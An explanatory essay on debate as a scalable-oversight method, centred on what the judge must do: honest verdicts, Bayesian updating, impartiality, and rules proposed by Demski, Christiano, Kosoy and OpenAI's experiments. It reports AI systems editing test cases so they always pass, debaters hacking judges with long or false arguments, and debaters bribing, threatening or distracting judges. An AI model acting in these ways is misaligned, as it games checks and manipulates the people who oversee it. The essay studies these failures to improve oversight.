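# What debate-based AI oversight requires of its judge

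## The judge's part in a debate between AI systems

In debate, an AI safety method, two AI systems argue over a question before a judge. The judge, who may be a person or another AI system, decides which debater won, and training then rewards the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at the AI company OpenAI, proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They wanted a way to supervise AI systems on tasks that people can neither do themselves nor check unaided, a problem researchers now call scalable oversight.

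Much of current AI training relies on human feedback. People rate a model's outputs, and training makes highly rated behaviour more common. This works when people can recognise good work. Few people could control each joint of a robot to make it do a backflip, for example, but anyone can see whether it has done one. Other tasks are harder to check. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes AI systems that, in slightly misconfigured training environments for software engineering, edit the test cases to always pass instead of solving the problem. A supervisor who looks only at the test results would think the system had succeeded, and even an expert would find it very difficult to judge everything the system did.

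A second AI system could check the work and point out the flaw. Its objection might be wrong too, or dishonest, so the first system should have a chance to answer it, and so on. Debate is a bet that following such an argument takes less ability than finding the answer. The blog post accompanying OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018) compares the judge to a jury listening to expert witnesses. The paper uses the board game Go as its example. A novice cannot tell whether a move by AlphaZero, a program of superhuman strength, is good. But if another copy of the program plays the best reply and the two copies finish the game, the novice can count the score.

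### One debate from question to reward

Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Two debaters, Alice and Bob, give their answers: Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. At this point the judge would probably pick Bali, which sounds warmer. The debaters then take turns making short statements. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, which had not occurred to the judge, and the judge now favours Alaska. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind, and resigns. The judge's certainty is not a reason to stop, because the judge might have felt certain after the opening answers, and again after Alice's remark about the passport.

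The debaters leave out some considerations relevant to the choice, such as Bali's beaches or the Alaskan winter. If Alice drops Alaska halfway and proposes Hawaii, she loses, because Bali was a sufficient answer to her opening claim. Irving and colleagues picture the full case for an answer as a tree of all possible points and counterpoints, far too large to show anyone. A debate traces one path through it. If both debaters are strong, and each steers towards the other's weakest point, the end of that path is evidence about the whole tree.

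The verdict then becomes the reward in a zero-sum game, where whatever one debater gains the other loses. In a recent version, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, sampled a judge model's verdict eight times per debate and divided one point in proportion to the votes, so six votes out of eight gave one side 0.75 and the other 0.25. Training proceeds by self-play, in which a single model argues both sides of many debates and a learning algorithm reinforces the winning arguments. Irving and colleagues expect a second model, trained to predict human verdicts, to judge most of these debates to save human time. After training, the model can respond to a user's question with just its opening answer, without a debate.

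### The verdict as a training signal

The judge's verdict therefore both selects an answer to the question and trains the debaters to use the kinds of argument that win. A juror who is swayed by long speeches decides some cases wrongly, but a judge with the same weakness also trains debaters to make long speeches.

A trained debater can exploit flaws in the judge to win with bad arguments or wrong answers, which is usually called judge hacking. Kenton and colleagues saw this in debates about mathematics problems, where one player wrote a solution and a critic attacked it before a weaker judge model. In early runs without a word limit, the critic's statements grew much longer and it soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. With a limit of up to 150 words, debate kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer than training without a critic, where the reward kept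 rising while the solutions got worse. Kenton and colleagues still think judge hacking is probably the default result unless the designer restricts the players.

A single wrong verdict can also lead the learner to make several mistakes. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) prove in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that for some learning problems, *k* corrupted verdicts force a number of mistakes proportional to *k* times *d*, where *d* is the most mistakes the best learner would make with a faultless judge.

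If training goes well, the debaters reach a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither debater can gain by changing only its own. Irving and colleagues base their case on the claim that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, they hope, both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every equilibrium. But which strategies form an equilibrium depends on the judge. Suppose the debate is about where to go on holiday, and the judge ignores passports and prices and always rules for the hotter destination. Both debaters would learn to open with the hottest place on Earth, and neither could do better by switching, so this would be an equilibrium even though the place would make a terrible holiday.

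### Beliefs before and after

A debate works by changing the judge's mind, so it matters where the judge started. A prior is the set of probabilities that a reasoner assigns before seeing the evidence at hand, and the posterior is what those probabilities become afterwards. Bayes' rule gives the correct step from one to the other. For a claim C and evidence E:

P(C | E) = P(E | C) × P(C) / [P(E | C) × P(C) + P(E | not C) × P(not C)]

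Suppose the judge of the holiday debate gives a 30% chance that the passport will arrive in time. Bob then produces a notice advertising a two-week service. The judge thinks such a notice would turn up in 80% of the cases where the passport arrives in time and in 20% of the cases where it does not. The posterior is 0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.38, or about 63%, so the judge leans towards Bali. A judge who started at 5% and read the notice the same way would reason just as correctly but end at about 17% and stay with Alaska.

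Some experiments record these beliefs directly. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had human judges state their probabilities before the debate and again on every turn. The questions were about science-fiction stories that only the debaters had read, so the judges began with almost no information, and in 91% of debates their priors lay between 45% and 55%. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) instead chose their sample so that about half of the judges started with a false belief about the topic, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. This is closer to the situation a real judge is likely to face.

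### Consultancy, and who chooses the answers

Michael and colleagues also introduced the standard comparison for debate, called consultancy. A single adviser argues for one answer to the same judge, and chance decides whether that answer is right. They meant it as a worst case of training on human feedback, where a lone model addresses a rater who cannot tell true answers from merely plausible ones. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) concede that consultancy is probably a weak baseline, because half of the advisers have to argue for a wrong answer.

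Most debate experiments also assign positions, giving one debater the right answer to defend and the other a wrong one. In the original protocol, both debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one. Irving and colleagues consider this a merit because neither debater then has the job of fooling the judge. They did assign a liar in their own small experiment, reasoning that if the honest side beats any liar, a debater free to choose would do best to be honest.

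In training, a model would normally defend the answer it prefers. If that answer is wrong and the model persuades the judge, training could entrench the mistake. Kenton and colleagues studied this kind of persuasion in 2024, using language models in every role. They let either a consultant arguing alone or one of two debaters defend the answer the model would have given anyway. Judges believed the consultant about equally often whether its answer was right or wrong. When an opponent was present, they rejected far more of the wrong answers, but also somewhat more of the right ones.

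### What the complexity result assumes

The best-known theoretical argument for debate comes from computational complexity, the study of how much time and memory problems require. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. Working alone, such an algorithm can settle the questions in a class called P. If a single adviser gives it a solution to check, it can settle the questions in NP, which resemble sudoku in that a solution may be hard to find but is quick to check. With two opposed debaters who play perfectly over polynomially many turns, it can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains NP, and most computer scientists believe it is much larger,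 though nobody has proved it.

The proof relies on the debaters taking turns. H(q, x, y) = 1 means that the judge H rules for Alice, given the question q, Alice's statement x and Bob's reply y. If both debaters play optimally, Alice wins exactly when ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1, that is, when she can make a statement for which the judge rules for her whatever Bob replies. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for all", and formulas with polynomially many alternating quantifiers can express every problem in PSPACE.

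Irving and colleagues' example of counting primes, scaled down here to the numbers below 16, shows how such a weak judge can catch a false answer. There are six primes below 16, but Alice claims seven. The judge can add and can test a single number, but has no time to test them all. Alice must split her count between the numbers below 8 and those from 8 to 15, and she says four and three. Bob knows that the only primes in the upper half are 11 and 13, so he challenges her count there. She then claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob challenges the second count. After two more challenges, Alice is committed to the claim that 15 is prime. The judge tests 15, finds that it is not prime, and rules against her. Each challenge halves the range, so Bob can expose a false count over 2ⁿ numbers in about *n* challenges. Alice would therefore have done better to give the correct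 count at the start.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, have since shown that the judge can decide a debate by reading very little. In one of their protocols, Alice writes out every step of a computation, Bob points to one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For a circuit of about a million logic gates, the judge reads about 23 bits. However, a mistake in that one check can reverse the verdict.

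The theory assumes a very capable judge who is, in the words of the 2018 paper, "limited but free of error", with no stake in the outcome and no preferred conclusion. It also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Under the theorem, one can choose a judge to suit a given problem. In practice, the judge is whoever is available, and the open question is which problems that person can settle. Lechner and colleagues add that training may never find a winning strategy even if one exists, since real debaters have to learn how the judge rules from the verdicts. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect practical systems to reach all of PSPACE.

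### Doubts about human judgment

They do conclude from it that there must be some threshold of judging ability above which the debaters' own capacity is practically the only limit on what debate can do. They leave it to experiment to determine whether people are above that threshold. One obvious danger is belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already agrees with its conclusion. But in the section "Is honesty actually the best policy?" they set bias aside and ask whether even an unbiased person would judge well enough.

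Many judgments combine several lines of evidence, but a debate follows only one. One debater could summarize all the evidence and let the other attack any part of the summary. This works perfectly when the parts simply add up, but Irving and colleagues are unsure whether it works otherwise. In the holiday example, Bali's beaches are worth a lot in the dry season and little in heavy rain, so a judge could assess the beaches and the weather correctly, each on its own, and still rank the two places wrongly.

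A sophisticated argument may also depend on concepts the judge does not have. If debaters can handle a concept by fixed rules, the judge only needs to check that they followed the rules. For example, someone who has never heard of a "forgetful functor" can still see that a conclusion about one follows from agreed premises. But people constantly reason with concepts that nobody has reduced to rules, and the judge cannot check that reasoning mechanically.

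The last and most fundamental doubt is whether people can reason well enough to judge these debates. OpenAI wrote in the blog post that "humans might simply be poor judges". A judge may need to understand probability to weigh evidence properly, and even better arguments may require methods of reasoning that no human yet knows. A debater would first have to convince the judge that such a method is sound, which might be impossible. More care or time would not obviously help. Irving and colleagues reply only that a sophisticated enough judge could overcome these difficulties under simple conditions, and they admit that this may fail once AI systems rely on powerful but informal reasoning.

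For debate to train truthful systems, then, its judge has to meet a number of requirements:

- The judge gives honest verdicts, ruling for the answer that he, she or it believes more likely to be true, or stating an actual probability. (Some critics doubt that even this would reward honest debaters.)
- The judge acts in good faith, with no stake in which answer wins.
- The judge reasons correctly from the evidence, moving from prior to posterior roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes.
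- The judge starts from a suitable prior, one that the evidence debaters can actually produce is able to shift.
- The judge understands enough to tell a refutation from a bluff, including in arguments too large for anyone to check in full.
- The judge makes few errors, and above all few systematic ones, since those are the errors that debaters learn to exploit.

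## Whether honest verdicts train honest debaters

The first requirement looks the easiest to meet, since a judge only has to rule for the answer that seems more likely to be true. Irving and colleagues add little to this guidance, asking the judge to pick the debater who gave the most true, useful information. But the verdict is also the debaters' reward, so an honest judge can still reward bad arguing. In *How should AI debate be judged?*, the researcher Abram Demski (posting as abramdemski, 2020) argued that honest judging would train debaters badly for this reason. He grants that pointing out a flaw in an argument may be easier than hiding one, but he has doubts about the judge.

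Demski wants a judge's instructions to meet three conditions. They should make truthful answers the equilibrium for the kind of question at issue. They should give useful feedback before the debaters reach that equilibrium, because otherwise they may never reach it. And people, perhaps with some coaching, should be able to follow the instructions both early in training, when the debaters argue badly, and later, when they argue well.

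Demski compares the problem to high-school debating. A judge there who voted for whichever side she ended up agreeing with would seldom reward a good speech, because the topics are familiar and even a good speech rarely changes her mind. A judge may learn more from a debate between AI systems, so he thinks the comparison only partly applies. Still, an honest judge has no way to encourage a debater who has improved but is not yet convincing.

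### Adding a list two numbers at a time

Demski's main example is a judge who can add only two numbers and wants AI systems to add long lists. Suppose the list is 14, 9, 17, 10, 6, 12, 15, 8, which adds up to 91, and Alice says 92. If she splits her claim, as in the prime-counting debate, she might say that the first four numbers make 50 and the last four make 42. Bob knows that the last four make 41, so he challenges that half. Alice splits it into 18 and 24. Bob challenges the 24, and the judge adds 15 and 8 and gets 23.

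The judge has checked only one pair, so Alice's mistake does not prove that Bob should win. Bob's own total may be wrong, and Alice may have the right total in spite of her mistake, for example if the first four numbers really make 51. An honest judge has to work out how much evidence the mistake gives about the answer.

Early in training, a false claim may be very weak evidence that a debater's total is wrong, because both debaters make mistakes all the time. Suppose the judge is 55% confident that Alice's total is right, and thinks Bob would catch her in a false subtotal in 80% of the debates where her total is right and 90% of those where it is wrong. If Bob catches her, Bayes' rule lowers the judge's confidence to about 52%. The honest verdict still goes to Alice, so training rewards her even though the judge has just seen her make a false claim. Splitting the list doesn't help either,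 since the judge has no reason to believe what either debater says about the halves.

More training does not fix this problem if the judge stays distrustful. Even if both debaters learn to split lists perfectly, the judge checks only a few of the sums in the transcript, and a judge who believes only those sums cannot work out the total.

A trusting judge has the opposite problem. In the version of debate Demski had in mind, Alice answers first and Bob has to give a different answer. Once Alice is good at the task, she gives the right answer and Bob has to defend a wrong one. A judge who knows this might start out 98% confident in Alice. If Bob then produces evidence that is ten times likelier to turn up when she is wrong, the judge's confidence only drops to 83%, and the judge still rules for her. Alice can therefore ignore Bob's objections and still win, so her reward no longer depends on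 her staying honest. The judge also doesn't know how to interpret a lie from Alice, since at this stage she is never supposed to lie. It could be a slip with no bearing on her answer.

Demski allows that a moderately trusting judge might do better than either of these, but he had not seen an argument for it.

### Punishing bad arguments

An obvious remedy is to judge the arguing itself. School debates often treat a claim as true if nobody opposes it and as false if somebody refutes it, unless somebody refutes the refutation in turn. Demski rejects this rule quickly because it rewards whoever speaks last. If Alice has the final turn, she only needs to say that Bob has added wrongly. (In the prime-counting debate the last word is worth nothing, because the judge tests the final claim directly.)

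He spends longer on a rule suggested by the holiday debate, where Alice loses when she drops Alaska and proposes Hawaii. Under this rule, a debater loses by being the first to say something the judge recognises as false. The opponent may help the judge recognise the falsehood, but only with arguments the judge can accept on their merits. If neither debater says anything recognisably false, the judge rules honestly as before.

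Bob now wins the debate about the list, because Alice said 24. Demski at first thought this was a good rule, since each debater would learn to stay honest for longer than the other. But Alice can instead say "92" and stop. Bob can answer that the halves make 50 and 41, but on a long list he has no time to prove it, and Alice can call him a liar without saying where he went wrong. Since the judge has recognised no falsehood, he falls back on his honest opinion, which favours Alice because first answers are usually right. Saying more would only give Bob something to attack, so debaters learn under this rule to explain as little as possible.

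### Treating silence as agreement

Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of debate, replied under Demski's post with a rule for the judge that depends on how many rounds are left. With no rounds left, the judge makes a best guess from what the debaters have said. With N + 1 rounds left and no challenge from either side, the judge assumes that each debater could have defended all their statements in a debate of N rounds, and gives the best answer on that assumption. If the debaters disagree about a smaller claim, they hold a shorter debate about it, and the winner of that debate wins the whole debate. A debater who supports their answer beats one who neither supports their own nor challenges the other's.

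This takes away the advantage of saying nothing. Suppose Alice says "92" and Bob says that the two halves add up to 50 and 41. If Alice does not challenge him, the judge accepts both subtotals, adds them and rules for 91. If she disputes the 41, the debate moves to the last four numbers. Bob splits them into two pairs, which he says add up to 18 and 23, and the judge can check whichever subtotal Alice disputes.

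The judge's confidence builds up in the same way. The judge can vouch for the sum of two numbers with no rounds left, four numbers with one round left, and eight with two. Christiano hopes that a similar induction works for ordinary questions, where the steps are much less tidy. He says that what a judge may infer when two conflicting answers could each survive N rounds is "basically the open research question".

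He also admits that the assumption is false early in training, when debaters miss many bad claims. Even at the end of training, silence shows only that neither debater expected to gain much from a challenge. The rule therefore meets Demski's first condition better than the second.

Demski also worried that a debater who knows when the debate will end can save an unsupported claim for the last turn, and that a debater can argue in a circle too long for the debate to expose. Christiano answered that the judge should give little credence to a claim that the remaining rounds cannot settle, unless it is self-evident, so near the end "I suspect X" should beat "definitely X". In a circular argument, the judge is unsure of the last claim and so remains unsure of everything that depends on it. Demski remained sceptical that debaters would reliably produce large arguments that end in something checkable.

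### Keeping the judge from knowing who is right

Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher who replied to Demski, thought that the judge should just give an honest opinion and that the designers should change the rest of the setup. To address the lack of feedback early on, she suggested first training the system on debates between people. It could also learn from other observations of human behaviour, since the judge's ruling is itself human behaviour.

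For the trusting judge, her solution was to assign positions. If the question has a yes-or-no answer, one debater argues for yes and the other for no, and the judge cannot tell in advance which of them has the easy job. Demski agreed that this greatly reduces his worries. But one debater now has to defend a wrong answer however good the training is, so there can be no equilibrium in which both tell the truth. Success then means that a long enough debate usually exposes the false side. Demski also passed on an objection from Misha Yagudin that yes-or-no questions are rarely so simple, because the best answer is often "it depends", or that the question rests on a mistake.

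Kosoy had a second scheme for debates in which each debater chooses their own answer. The judge states a probability p₁ that the first debater's answer is correct and a probability p₂ that the second's is. The first debater receives p₁ − p₂ and the second receives p₂ − p₁. If the first answers 91, the second answers 92, and the judge assigns these answers probabilities of 70% and 20%, the first debater gets 0.5 and the second gets −0.5. If both give the right answer, both get zero.

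Demski objected that when both debaters give the same answer and receive zero reward, they learn nothing from that round. Since both are normally copies of the same neural network, they might also agree on a wrong answer long before they find the right one. Kosoy replied that a learning algorithm that receives zero reward still has an incentive to find a higher one. Rohin Shah, also in the comments, considered this an ordinary exploration problem. Designers could sample new answers when the first two match, or reward the debaters for varying their answers early in training and gradually withdraw that reward.

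But Kosoy conceded that equal treatment of the debaters is not enough to keep the judge alert. As the answers improve, the judge may get used to giving high scores and stop scrutinising the arguments. To prevent this, she proposed four AI systems. Two give answers and then leave, and the other two debate those answers for the usual reward, p₁ − p₂. A coin toss, which only the two answerers see, decides whose answer is the serious one. That answerer earns the probability that the judge gives to its answer, and the other answerer loses the same amount. The other answerer therefore wants to draw the judge away from the serious answer, and the judge doesn't know which one that is. Demski had considered hiding from the judge who answered first, but saw that a debater might persuade the judge that the other answer looks like one picked after seeing a better one. In Kosoy's version the debaters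 don't know the result of the toss either, though they could presumably still guess.

Scott Garrabrant's proposal, which Demski relayed, goes further and has the two sides defend unrelated claims, A and B. Each claim has a defender and a critic. A's defender is on a team with B's critic, B's defender is on a team with A's critic, and the judge decides which team did better. The two sides are then very unlikely to pick the same answer. Nobody has to decide whether two answers conflict, which can be hard if, for example, one answer to a question about irrigation is about fluid mechanics and another is about how to share the benefits of a public project.

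The trained system has only learned to defend claims, so users would have to get answers from it indirectly. For instance, a user could ask it to defend the claim that the user will build a rocket by following the first suggestion in its defence. Demski thought that this resolved his difficulty completely. Kosoy disagreed, because a judge could still come to expect good claims and stop checking them. Shah saw no loss of safety, since each side still has a matched opponent looking for flaws, but he thought that two answers to the same question are easier to compare. Unrelated claims do seem a real problem for an honest judge, who may well believe both and have to decide which team did better on some other ground.

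### Paying for each reply

Demski later tried changing how debaters are scored instead. Earlier arguments for debate mostly relied on factored cognition, the idea that people can settle hard questions by breaking them into easy ones. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, he assumes only that every bad argument has a "defeater", an explanation of its flaw that would convince the judge. The judge scores each turn immediately, as if no one will answer it. A debater gets 1 point for a reply that seems decisive and the opponent loses 2, but there is no penalty for conceding.

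In his example, a person asks what to do with a $100 bill. The first debater suggests buying a kitten. The second objects that the person may have to move to an apartment that does not allow pets, and suggests bringing donuts to work instead. The judge finds this convincing, so the second debater has 1 point and the first has −2. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten, and that the person's colleagues are too health-conscious to eat many donuts. The judge finds this convincing too, so both debaters now have −1, and the second concedes.

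The penalty for being refuted is larger than the gain from a convincing reply, so that a losing debater will give up. Suppose Bob considers a false but convincing reply. With probability p the debate stops before Alice can answer, and otherwise she refutes him. If he lost 1 point when refuted, he would expect 1 − (1 − p) = p, so he would always gain a little by lying. If he loses 2 points, he expects 1 − 2(1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is negative as long as p is below one half. Because the points add up turn by turn, one lie gives Bob no reason to tell another, whereas a losing debater in an ordinary debate with a single verdict at the end might as well keep fighting.

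Shah's criticism was that the same penalty also deters honest debaters. If Alice opens with a lie and Bob refutes it, Alice may convince the judge with a false reply. When the chance of that is above one half, Bob expects to lose points by telling the truth, so he concedes and the lie goes unchallenged. Under zero-sum rewards, he would at least have objected. Vojtech Kovarik had already warned that non-zero-sum rewards could give debaters a reason not to point out each other's mistakes.

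Shah also argued more generally that if every argument, true or false, has some reply that would convince the judge, then the rewards don't distinguish honest debaters from dishonest ones, and no way of scoring the judge's rulings can make honesty the only equilibrium. If instead some true arguments have no convincing reply, and the debate is long enough to reach them, the honest debater can make an argument that the opponent can't convincingly answer, and ordinary zero-sum rewards already work. Demski conceded that he had given little reason to prefer his own scoring. He still hoped that, even if true arguments always have convincing replies, debaters have more trouble finding them during training than finding convincing replies to false arguments. If so, success depends less on the rewards than on how easily a false reply convinces the judge.

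### What OpenAI told its human judges

Meanwhile, OpenAI had been testing debate rules with people. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates from the second half of 2019 about physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. One human debater honestly defended the right answer and another defended a clearly worse one, before a judge who found the physics confusing. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. They set the bar this high because they wanted honesty to have a clear and systematic advantage.

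The first debates were free-form, and they did not work reliably even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater could pretend not to understand a question, or change the subject by asking a new one. Judges found it hard to keep track of which objections the debaters had dealt with. Judges also did worse when the dishonest debater chose how to break the problem down, because every statement could then be true and the argument could still lead to the wrong answer.

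Beth Barnes, who ran these experiments, doubts that closer reading would have solved the problem. In an interview with Filan (2021), she describes a layperson listening to two physicists who each say the other has made a mistake. The physicists know which mistake is real, but the layperson cannot tell which accusation to follow up.

The team therefore let the debaters narrow the dispute. In each round, both support their position with two to four claims, in at most 250 characters, and object to the other's claims. Each debater then concedes or challenges the objections. One challenged objection becomes the topic of the next round, and the winner of the last round wins the debate. Later rules took a small part of a debater's score for choosing where to go next. Barnes told Filan that a debater who knows where the flaw is can recover those points at the end, while one who is bluffing keeps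 losing points without finding a flaw.

But short claims turned out to be ambiguous. One dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. In one step "the iceberg" had to mean the ice alone, and in another it had to mean the ice together with the air. The debater could choose whichever meaning made the step under attack true.

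The team's answer was cross-examination. The opponent questions a copy of the debater saved when it made the original statement, so the copy has no information about which step is now under attack. If the copy answers "only the ice", the opponent attacks one step, and if it answers "ice and air", the opponent attacks the other. If several copies disagree, the opponent shows the judge the contradiction. Human debaters can't be copied, so one version of the rules instead used a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate.

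Barnes and colleagues told their judges to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest, rather than asking them for a plain honest verdict. Judges were to rule against a debater if they had strong evidence that the debater was lying, and to treat anything both debaters agreed on as true. This is close to the falsehood rule that Demski rejected, but it treats silence as agreement, which closes the gap he found. Barnes and colleagues chose this approach because spotting a lie can be much easier than weighing two whole cases.

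The assumption will often be false, but they argue that this does not affect the best strategy. If the judge prefers an honest debater to any dishonest one more than half the time, honesty is the best way to play, however the judge decides between two liars. But this claim is only about the equilibrium, and they worry that a judge who rewards only complete honesty gives a learner no credit for lying less, which is Demski's second condition again. One reader suggested that the problem might be smaller than it looks, because when both debaters lie, the one who lies more often will tend to slip up first and lose.

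They were also unsure how judges should interpret a concession. They told judges that a conceded objection was probably sound, but were fairly certain that this instruction was wrong. Suppose an honest debater would win 90% of the time after conceding an objection, but only 85% of the time if the next round were about that objection. The debater then does better by conceding, even though the judge would very likely have rejected the objection.

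By the end of 2020, the judge's question had also changed. Barnes and Christiano explain in *Debate update* that it is often unclear whether a statement is true (their example is "The King of France is bald"), so they asked judges which of two answers was better. This can reward overconfidence. If something has a 98% chance of being true and the dishonest debater says 99.99%, that debater's answer will look better 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano dealt with this by scoring the debaters' stated probabilities in a way that rewards accurate forecasts.

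Workers hired online as judges were often inattentive or reasoned poorly, so Barnes and Christiano accepted only people who answered all five questions on a reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong. The physics requirement was meant to ensure that the debates would still be hard for them. Barnes and Christiano thought the rules dealt fairly well with evasion and ambiguity, but not with long arguments whose flaw neither debater can locate.

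### When an honest verdict is enough

Demski's objections are weakest when the judge can follow the whole argument and does not know beforehand which side is right. Kosoy points out that debate can still be useful in such cases, because an AI system may find an answer much faster than people could and then explain it in full. An honest verdict then rewards the debater who is right, provided that false claims are usually exposed.

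The mathematics debates of Kenton and colleagues are some evidence that plain verdicts can work in training, since the judge only had to decide whether a solution was correct. The judge does not know at first whether the solution is right. But if the solver became right almost every time, a judge who noticed might stop listening to the critic, as Demski feared.

Judging larger arguments takes more than honesty. Barnes told Filan that a transcript should not necessarily convince the judge by itself, since it supports the answer only if the unchallenged claims were correct. An honest judge can believe that those claims are correct once the debaters are good at challenging false ones. Christiano accordingly expects that if debate works, and the judge believes that it works, his rule and honest judging will eventually give the same verdicts. This expectation assumes that debate works, so it cannot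 be used to show that it does. Until the debaters have that skill, either the judge has to follow a convention that is not yet true, or the debaters have to learn to argue in some other way first, for example from human debates.

It is uncertain whether training reaches the equilibrium. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models on a version of debate in which one side splits up a claim and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true. The rewards closely followed the theory, and much stronger models checked the final claims. The debaters still ended up exploiting weaknesses in the estimates or playing in ways that revealed nothing. Results from models with about a billion parameters are poor evidence about stronger systems, but they show that good incentives at the equilibrium do not guarantee that training will reach it.

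These rules also work only if the judge keeps following them, which Barnes said OpenAI's work had basically assumed. But a debater might persuade the judge to ignore the instructions, for example by dropping the topic and warning that the judge will suffer horribly for picking the other answer.

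## Good faith and impartiality in the judge

A judge may rule for the wrong answer by mistake, or may do so knowingly because of a bribe, a threat, sympathy for one side or a wish to do good. Demski and Christiano discussed what to tell the judge to do, but even a judge who is skilled at finding the truth may not follow those instructions.

Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, revisit an experiment in which 31 US federal judges decided a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. Some read a precedent that favoured upholding the conviction, and others read one that favoured overturning it. The experimenters also varied the defendant, who had either expressed deep regret and worked for reconciliation after the war or publicly ridiculed the tribunal. These differences were legally irrelevant, but the judges ruled more often for the sympathetic defendant and tended to discount the precedent.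 Law students followed the precedent more closely and cared less about the defendant's character. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, did the same when Posner and Saran gave it the case. The federal judges presumably knew more law than the students, so ignorance of the law is unlikely to explain why they gave the precedent less weight.

An impartial judge still has to be open to persuasion. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), which is about AI systems as legal decision-makers, describes two kinds of bad judge, one who never changes their view and one who always sides with the most convincing advocate.

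### An offer unrelated to the question

The AI safety researcher Joe Collman argues in *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won't answer your question* that strong debaters could win over even a well-meaning judge by changing the subject. He has in mind a consequentialist judge, who chooses whatever seems likely to have the best consequences. Suppose the question is "What is 2 + 2?" and Alice answers "4". Bob instead describes something people could do immediately to reduce the risk of human extinction, and argues convincingly that ruling for him would be best for the world.

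Collman thinks the judge may well rule for Bob. The instructions ask for the best answer to the question, but a consequentialist judge will choose the ruling that would do the most good once enough is at stake. Perfect debaters always have extremely valuable information to offer, so a lot is always at stake. There is no reason to expect this information to be related to the question.

The judge can use Bob's plan whoever wins, but the ruling still matters because rewarding Bob encourages debaters to volunteer such information in future. Bob could have said "4" before describing his plan, but if answers have a length limit, that would leave less room for the plan. Collman concludes that perfect debaters will usually not answer the question at all. He is more than 99% confident that this is an issue for optimal play with human consequentialist judges, but only 70% sure that he has not overlooked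 a trivial fix and that designers cannot safely ignore the problem.

Collman would call it a good problem to have if a fully trained system always told people the most useful thing it could, but he worries about this behavior during training. A system might begin by clarifying questions, then extend its answers, and gradually stop answering the questions at all. This could start soon after it becomes better than its users at deciding what to ask next. Designers would then be unable to steer the training by choosing questions. They also couldn't stay safe by asking only about subjects on which they trust the judge, since a debater could move to a subject where the judge is easier to fool.

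Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, point out that debaters can bribe or coerce the judge without being able to carry out their promises and threats, as long as the judge believes they can. For example, a debater that will never run again after the debate could still promise the judge a cure for an illness. Kovařík and Carey suggest a second debate about whether a debater is arguing fairly, but warn that it may be harder to judge than the original question.

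### Why not just say "4"?

Some readers of Collman's post asked why the judge would not rule for "4" and use Bob's plan anyway. Collman replied with an example in which someone asks when to have lunch while the building is on fire. Alice answers that there is a fire, and persuades the judge that there are other serious dangers too. Bob suggests one o'clock. Collman thinks almost anyone would rule for Alice, if only to encourage more such warnings. One reader said he had assumed training was already over. Collman agreed that this would matter, and said he would expect the debaters to go back to answering the question if they knew training had ended and had no argument for ignoring it except the training signal.

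The judge could also rule for "4" today and ask about extinction tomorrow. Collman answers that even a short delay loses a lot. He roughly estimates that the expansion of the universe puts about two stars per second out of our reach forever, and that the risk of extinction makes the loss from each second of delay far greater. Few judges would start with this view, but the argument only requires that a very capable debater could persuade them of it or find a better reason to hurry.

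A judge might refuse to reward Bob to keep a system that answers questions. Collman finds this plausible but thinks it works only if Bob's offer is not much more valuable than a direct answer. Bob can reply that training needs direct answers only to important questions, and that "What is 2 + 2?" is not one of them.

Another reader argued that if rewarding Bob is good, there is no problem, and if it is bad, a rational judge would not do it, so the problem is just that people are irrational and open to manipulation. Collman answered that both cases will occur and will be hard to tell apart. If good systems sometimes ignore the question for good reasons, ignoring it is no longer a clear warning sign. This argument seems to require only that ignoring the question is sometimes justified, so it is harder to dismiss than the claim that perfect debaters nearly always change the subject.

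A third reader expected very strong debaters to break the judge's mind rather than offer a plan that works. Collman accepts that debate can fail in many ways, but his point is that questions may go unanswered even if the judge comes to believe only true statements.

### Collman's search for a fix

One possible fix is to discard the answer whenever a person judges and show users only answers from debates judged by an AI that predicts human verdicts. A person's ruling then doesn't affect which answer anyone sees. But it still trains the debaters, so Bob can make the same argument as before.

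Designers could also look for a judge who follows rules whatever the consequences, whom Collman calls "Kant 2.0". He doubts that such a person would resist a very persuasive debater. He also doubts that we would want a system built on this person's values, since such a judge might reward a correct answer that is dangerous to publish. *Silicon Formalism* (2026), a follow-up to *Judge AI*, also considers the possibility that good judging sometimes requires departing from formal rules to avoid injustice. If so, the students were not better judges than the federal judges, even though they followed the rules more closely.

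Collman is not much more hopeful about adding an advocate who argues only for following the rules. If a persuasive argument for following them existed, a perfect debater would already use it. An advocate who succeeds 30% of the time might occasionally save a debate, but would not be reliable.

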